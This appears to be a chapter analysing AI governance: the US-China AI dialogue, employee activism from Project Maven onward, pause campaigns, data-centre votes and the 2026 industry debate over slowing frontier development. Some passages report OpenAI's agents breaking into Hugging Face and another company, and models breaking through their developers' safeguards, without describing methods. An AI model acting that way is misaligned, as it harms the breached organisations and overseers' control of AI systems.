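Trump appears to object less to government power over AI than to rules that might slow American companies. Besides the testing agreements, he backed the voluntary White House accord with AI companies, and in June 2026 his government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, both wanted regulations.

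### China and the dialogue with the United States

China's government was regulating generative AI before the Bletchley summit, through Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The measures mostly concern the content AI systems produce for the public, which must uphold "core socialist values", rather than the severe risks that company policies address.

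In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for AI to stay under human control and for a testing system based on levels of risk. It also objected to exclusive groups of countries that hold back AI development elsewhere. In September 2024, a Chinese standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that covered severe risks in more detail, including the use of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and the loss of human control. The framework is non-binding guidance.

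The Chinese text's list of dangers resembles those in Western company policies, which is consistent with learning or emulation. But the Chinese drafters could have read the same scientific papers, and nothing in the text shows what persuaded them. Officials took the first formal step in each case, and some of those steps came too early for China to have been imitating Bletchley.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later, so the attack did not start the talks, though it may have made them more urgent. In September the two presidents met in Washington and also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

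The two governments described this agreement differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI dialogue" and does not mention any agreement on terminology. China's foreign ministry later said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, which is less than agreeing to use it.

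Both accounts say the governments would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and hold another round by the end of November. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry added that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the dialogue as part of their existing trade talks, and that they had already held a first session. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

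None of the four diffusion mechanisms fits this agreement well. Neither government was copying or coercing the other, and both could gain from being able to explain an incident before the other mistook it for an attack. The agreement is closer to the bargaining over missile defence, though much less demanding. The two governments still disagree about who should govern AI. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while Trump rejects global regulation.

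Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, taken from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xi's wording covers more than military use, but it does not commit either country to a particular rule.

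## What have employees, campaigners and the public changed in AI?

Eight years before Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI, thousands of Google employees tried to keep their company out of military work. They had no formal say, but they won much of what they asked for. Since then, employees, campaigners and voters have made many other demands of AI companies, with mixed results.

### Project Maven

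In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the American defence department with Project Maven, which used AI to interpret video and could improve the targeting of drone strikes. According to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, more than 3,100 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to withdraw from the project and to promise that Google would never "build warfare technology". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) gives a later count of more than 4,000. The philosopher Asaro, who supported the employees, cited a report that more than a dozen had resigned.

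In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. It pledged not to develop AI weapons but said it would still work with the military, as Casilli (2018) pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google*. That October it withdrew from the competition for a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some of the certifications the contract required.

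The employees almost certainly caused Google's decision on Maven. Google had taken the contract willingly, but gave it up within three months of the protest and adopted a policy close to the one in the employees' letter. However, the policy was narrower than they had demanded, and the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

The pledge also lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google removed it from its principles, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. No protest as large as the one in 2018 followed.

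In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let it use Anthropic's models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist similar pressure. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Google had risked losing some government business when it sided with its staff in 2018, but by 2026 the government had shown that it would punish a company for refusing its terms.

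### Why AI researchers had bargaining power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) uses two theories to explain successes like the Maven protest. One treats AI researchers as an epistemic community, like the strategists who shaped arms control. On this account, the researchers succeeded because they understood a new and uncertain subject, had access to ministers and executives, largely agreed with one another, and spoke up before governments had settled views.

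The other theory treats them as workers bargaining with an employer. Their power depends on how much a refusal would hurt the employer and how well they could withstand a dispute. Companies could not easily replace AI specialists. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. These specialists could afford to leave. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Google also depended on the goodwill of ordinary users, unlike a company that sells mainly to governments.

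A small group could sometimes secure a commitment. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

Other protests achieved less. Employees of several companies objected to contracts with American immigration agencies, without clear success. Google staff also protested in August 2018 against a censored search engine for China, and two of them complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Technology workers had few unions, and many had signed agreements not to speak publicly about their employers. Belfield expected universities to train many more AI specialists, which could make each one easier to replace. He also doubted that a larger community would stay as united.

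Employees have since shown that they can overrule a company's directors. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Employees do not always use their bargaining power to increase oversight, since here they used it against the body that was supposed to oversee the company's leaders. Google became less tolerant of protest, and in April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

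Recruitment still gives specialists some influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and names no practice that spread this way, but Belfield described the same mechanism. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that some candidates praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic.

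AI may weaken this influence. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote 80 per cent of its code, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. Belfield's argument depends on companies being unable to carry on without their specialists. If models take over more of the work, a walkout will disrupt the company less, although the few people who direct the models might become more valuable.

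### Open letters and protest groups

Campaigners outside the companies have asked for much larger concessions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter calling on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk.

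No developer paused in response to the letter, but it had some effect on politicians. The following month, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act said they agreed with the letter's core message, though not with everything in it, and called for an international summit on advanced AI. Britain announced one in June, but Sunak had met the heads of three AI companies by then, so the letter was at most one influence among several.

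The institute's demand in October 2025 was more lasting. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, ranging from leading AI researchers to the conservative activist Steve Bannon. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules were in place. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they introduced it after a series of incidents in which models broke through their developers' safeguards. The demand has therefore reached Congress, though the bill does not show that the petition was the reason.

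PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe. Its protests have usually drawn dozens of people. In 2025 it accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model before publishing a full account of its safety tests, and 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter it had organised. Google said it had kept its commitments. Other activists have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices, and one went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's in September 2025, but none of the three companies stopped development.

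These campaigners cite earlier technologies as evidence that a halt is possible. The signers of the 2023 letter wrote that "society has hit pause on other technologies", and gave human cloning and some research on dangerous viruses as examples. PauseAI's supporters often cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These precedents show that governments can restrain a technology before it causes the most harm. But few companies depended on human cloning for their income, and manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals, whereas AI developers have no substitute for more capable models.

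The campaign against autonomous weapons followed the precedent of the ban on landmines. It began in 2013, and that year governments agreed to discuss the weapons in the United Nations forum that had dealt with mines. Belfield reports that by 2020, 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the campaign's open letter, but governments had not agreed to a ban. He thought its prospects were like those of the landmine campaign at a similar stage. But landmine campaigners could show people the injuries, while campaigners against autonomous weapons had little evidence of harm because armies had hardly used the weapons.

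### Data centres

Opponents of data centres have won far more decisions. These buildings house the computers that run AI, and they need large amounts of electricity and often water. In November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and opponents of development won 40, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also included opposition to data centres in their platforms.

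In a local vote of this kind, the public decides directly, so the decision is easy to trace to the people who wanted it. The demand is also simple, and each building needs approval from a particular place. Supporters of AI protest see a parallel with the European campaign against genetically modified crops, which succeeded by pressuring a few retailers. But a company that loses a site can look for another, and most of these voters were not asking for safer AI.

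Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes a survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026. Sixty-five per cent opposed building data centres in their communities, including 52 per cent of Republicans. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent of the answers mentioned environmental damage, 15 per cent a worse quality of life and 10 per cent higher utility bills. Only 13 per cent of respondents expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

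### How much do voters care?

Americans also favour AI safety rules in polls. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, about 80 per cent of respondents preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is more useful than if it had simply asked whether AI should be safe. But the question combined safety with data security, which many people may care about for other reasons, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing the rules.

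It is harder to tell whether such opinions affect elections, because two polls in November 2026 seem to contradict each other. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities opposed a data centre in their community and more than half of voters called the subject a major factor in their choice. But Brent Buchanan, who runs a Republican polling firm, said AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 per cent.

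They probably answered different questions. A voter can call data centres a major factor but name prices when asked what mattered most. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries the Democrats should "crack down on", AI companies and data centres came up alongside health insurers and drug companies. Many people therefore seem to want tighter rules without choosing a candidate on that basis. A local ballot measure suits this opinion well because voters do not have to weigh the issue against anything else.

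The August survey also found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives by 48 to 25 per cent. The link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. This does not prove that the issue won votes, since people who had decided to vote for Democrats may then have adopted their candidates' view. A politician who reads these polls has good reason to oppose a local data centre, but much less reason to spend time on rules for testing AI models.

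### July to September 2026

Some company leaders had begun to call for a way to slow AI development before the incidents that made the idea prominent. According to Semafor, Anthropic argued on 5 June 2026 that the world needed a way to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Five days later, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

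On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and at least one other company, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents soon afterwards. Altman said the OpenAI incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he also said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

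On 28 July employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one.

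SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. The letter had more than 1,200 by 29 July, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division.

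OpenAI, as a company, endorsed the idea of pacing AI without committing to anything immediate. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes its statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough, and that OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the American government.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a pause of about two weeks in some training of its latest models. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported in mid-September that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, although OpenAI said it had restarted that run on 28 August.

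In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that he said AI companies were putting competition before safety. On 12 September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the OpenAI incident could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

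Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, to check whether it followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

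Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path. On 13 September Altman added that companies did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors.

Governments reacted with hostility. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, and quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. At the end of the month, Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, which includes outside auditors but no limit on pace.

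### Did the incidents matter more than either account?

The populist account fits the Maven protest but not the events of summer 2026. On that account, employees or the public apply pressure first, and company leaders resist before giving way. But Anthropic's leaders had called for an option to slow down seven weeks before the employees' letter, and several of the people who might have resisted the letter signed it. Altman attributed OpenAI's pause to the breach, and there was no large public protest before the pause.

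The elitist account predicts that leaders move first, for their own reasons. Anthropic fits this well, and may have acted partly out of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. A common limit on speed could help preserve its lead. Protecting a lead cannot explain why Altman agreed within hours, since by Karpf's account OpenAI was behind, although OpenAI gave up little by agreeing to admit evaluators.

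If incidents explain the change, we would expect people to change course soon after a shock, especially those who were unconvinced before it. OpenAI's pause is the best evidence for this, because Altman had been a leading advocate of faster development. The incident was also one of Amodei's two reasons for going further in September than he had in June.

But the incidents cannot explain the whole sequence. The employees' statement does not mention them and gives the automation of research as its reason. Its organisers had gathered more than 1,100 signatures at competing companies only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so they may well have started earlier. Responses to the incidents also differed, with Altman pausing training and Trump rejecting a slowdown. A shock may prompt people to act, but their interests and the proposals already available affect what they do.

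The incidents therefore explain the timing best, particularly at OpenAI, while the elitist account better explains who proposed the response. Checkel's account of social learning, in which officials rethink a policy after it fails, is compatible with both explanations. Amodei's essay may describe such learning, but it is a public statement, and the private records that could confirm it are unavailable.

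### Are highly paid specialists a movement?

High pay does not make someone part of the elite as the first chapter defined it. Many of the Google employees who signed the Maven letter earned far more than the average voter, but most neither made the decision nor advised those who did. They had to organise against their managers, so they acted as a movement.

*Pacing the Frontier* is a mixed case because many signatories have no authority over their company's plans, while others run the company or its research and politicians ask for their advice. The letter was addressed to the government, so employees and executives could sign it together without either conceding anything to the other. A letter asking Anthropic or OpenAI to stop a particular training run would have been a much harder test of the employees' power.

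The letter is therefore better evidence of an epistemic community than of a social movement, but that community is divided. That July, a rival open letter defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later. Open-weight models would make a coordinated slowdown harder, because developers cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. Belfield thought this kind of division could weaken the AI community's influence.

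Pay may still affect what specialists are willing to ask for. Many employees of AI companies own shares in their employer, so a long pause could cost them a lot of money. But savings also make it easier to resign, as Coxon did. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

### Expert persuasion or public campaigning?

People who worry about severe risks from AI disagree about whom to persuade. Those who favour expert persuasion argue that a few companies and officials make the important decisions, that the details are technical, and that loud campaigns can make a cause look extreme. Amodei made the last point in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published before the incidents. He wrote that some people warning about AI had used "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme action without enough evidence, and that this had contributed to a backlash.

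In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls this story false and unhelpful, and objects that Amodei makes his own position look moderate by dismissing anyone who states the danger more plainly. The events of 2023 partly support him. The pause letter appeared in March, and 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration on severe risks from AI by November. Any backlash against alarming language did not stop governments from acting that year, though it may have made opponents more determined later.

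The best evidence for expert persuasion is its speed, which no legislature has matched. Amodei proposed outside evaluators on 12 September and OpenAI agreed the same day. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR had been working inside Anthropic since mid-October. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, until January 2027, and would now wait 14 days after training a model before using it to help improve later ones.

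Supporters of public campaigning reply that companies choose how much to concede. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a law under which companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic's own wait is much shorter. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told a reporter that even 60 to 90 days was too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

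Companies may also lobby against what their leaders recommend. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, agreed with much of Amodei's second essay but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since written that federal rules should be a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Whether Anthropic now lobbies for such a bill will be better evidence of its position than what Amodei has written.

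Another argument for public campaigning is that expert advice has not persuaded Trump. Over a thousand specialists asked his government for tools to slow AI down, and the heads of the leading companies supported the idea, but he rejected a slowdown. Voters are harder for him to ignore than experts, and Democrats began to rewrite a federal bill in favour of stricter state laws within weeks of winning the November election.

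The public is angriest about issues other than AI safety, which makes campaigners' work harder. People who object to a data centre's noise and water use may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told Mills's magazine, *Newsweek*, that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing. That feeling could equally support a law on AI safety, limits on electricity prices or protection for jobs. Sanders and Casar are trying to direct it towards a ban on superintelligence. Their bill has not become law, and no AI developer has yet stopped training a model because the public demanded it.
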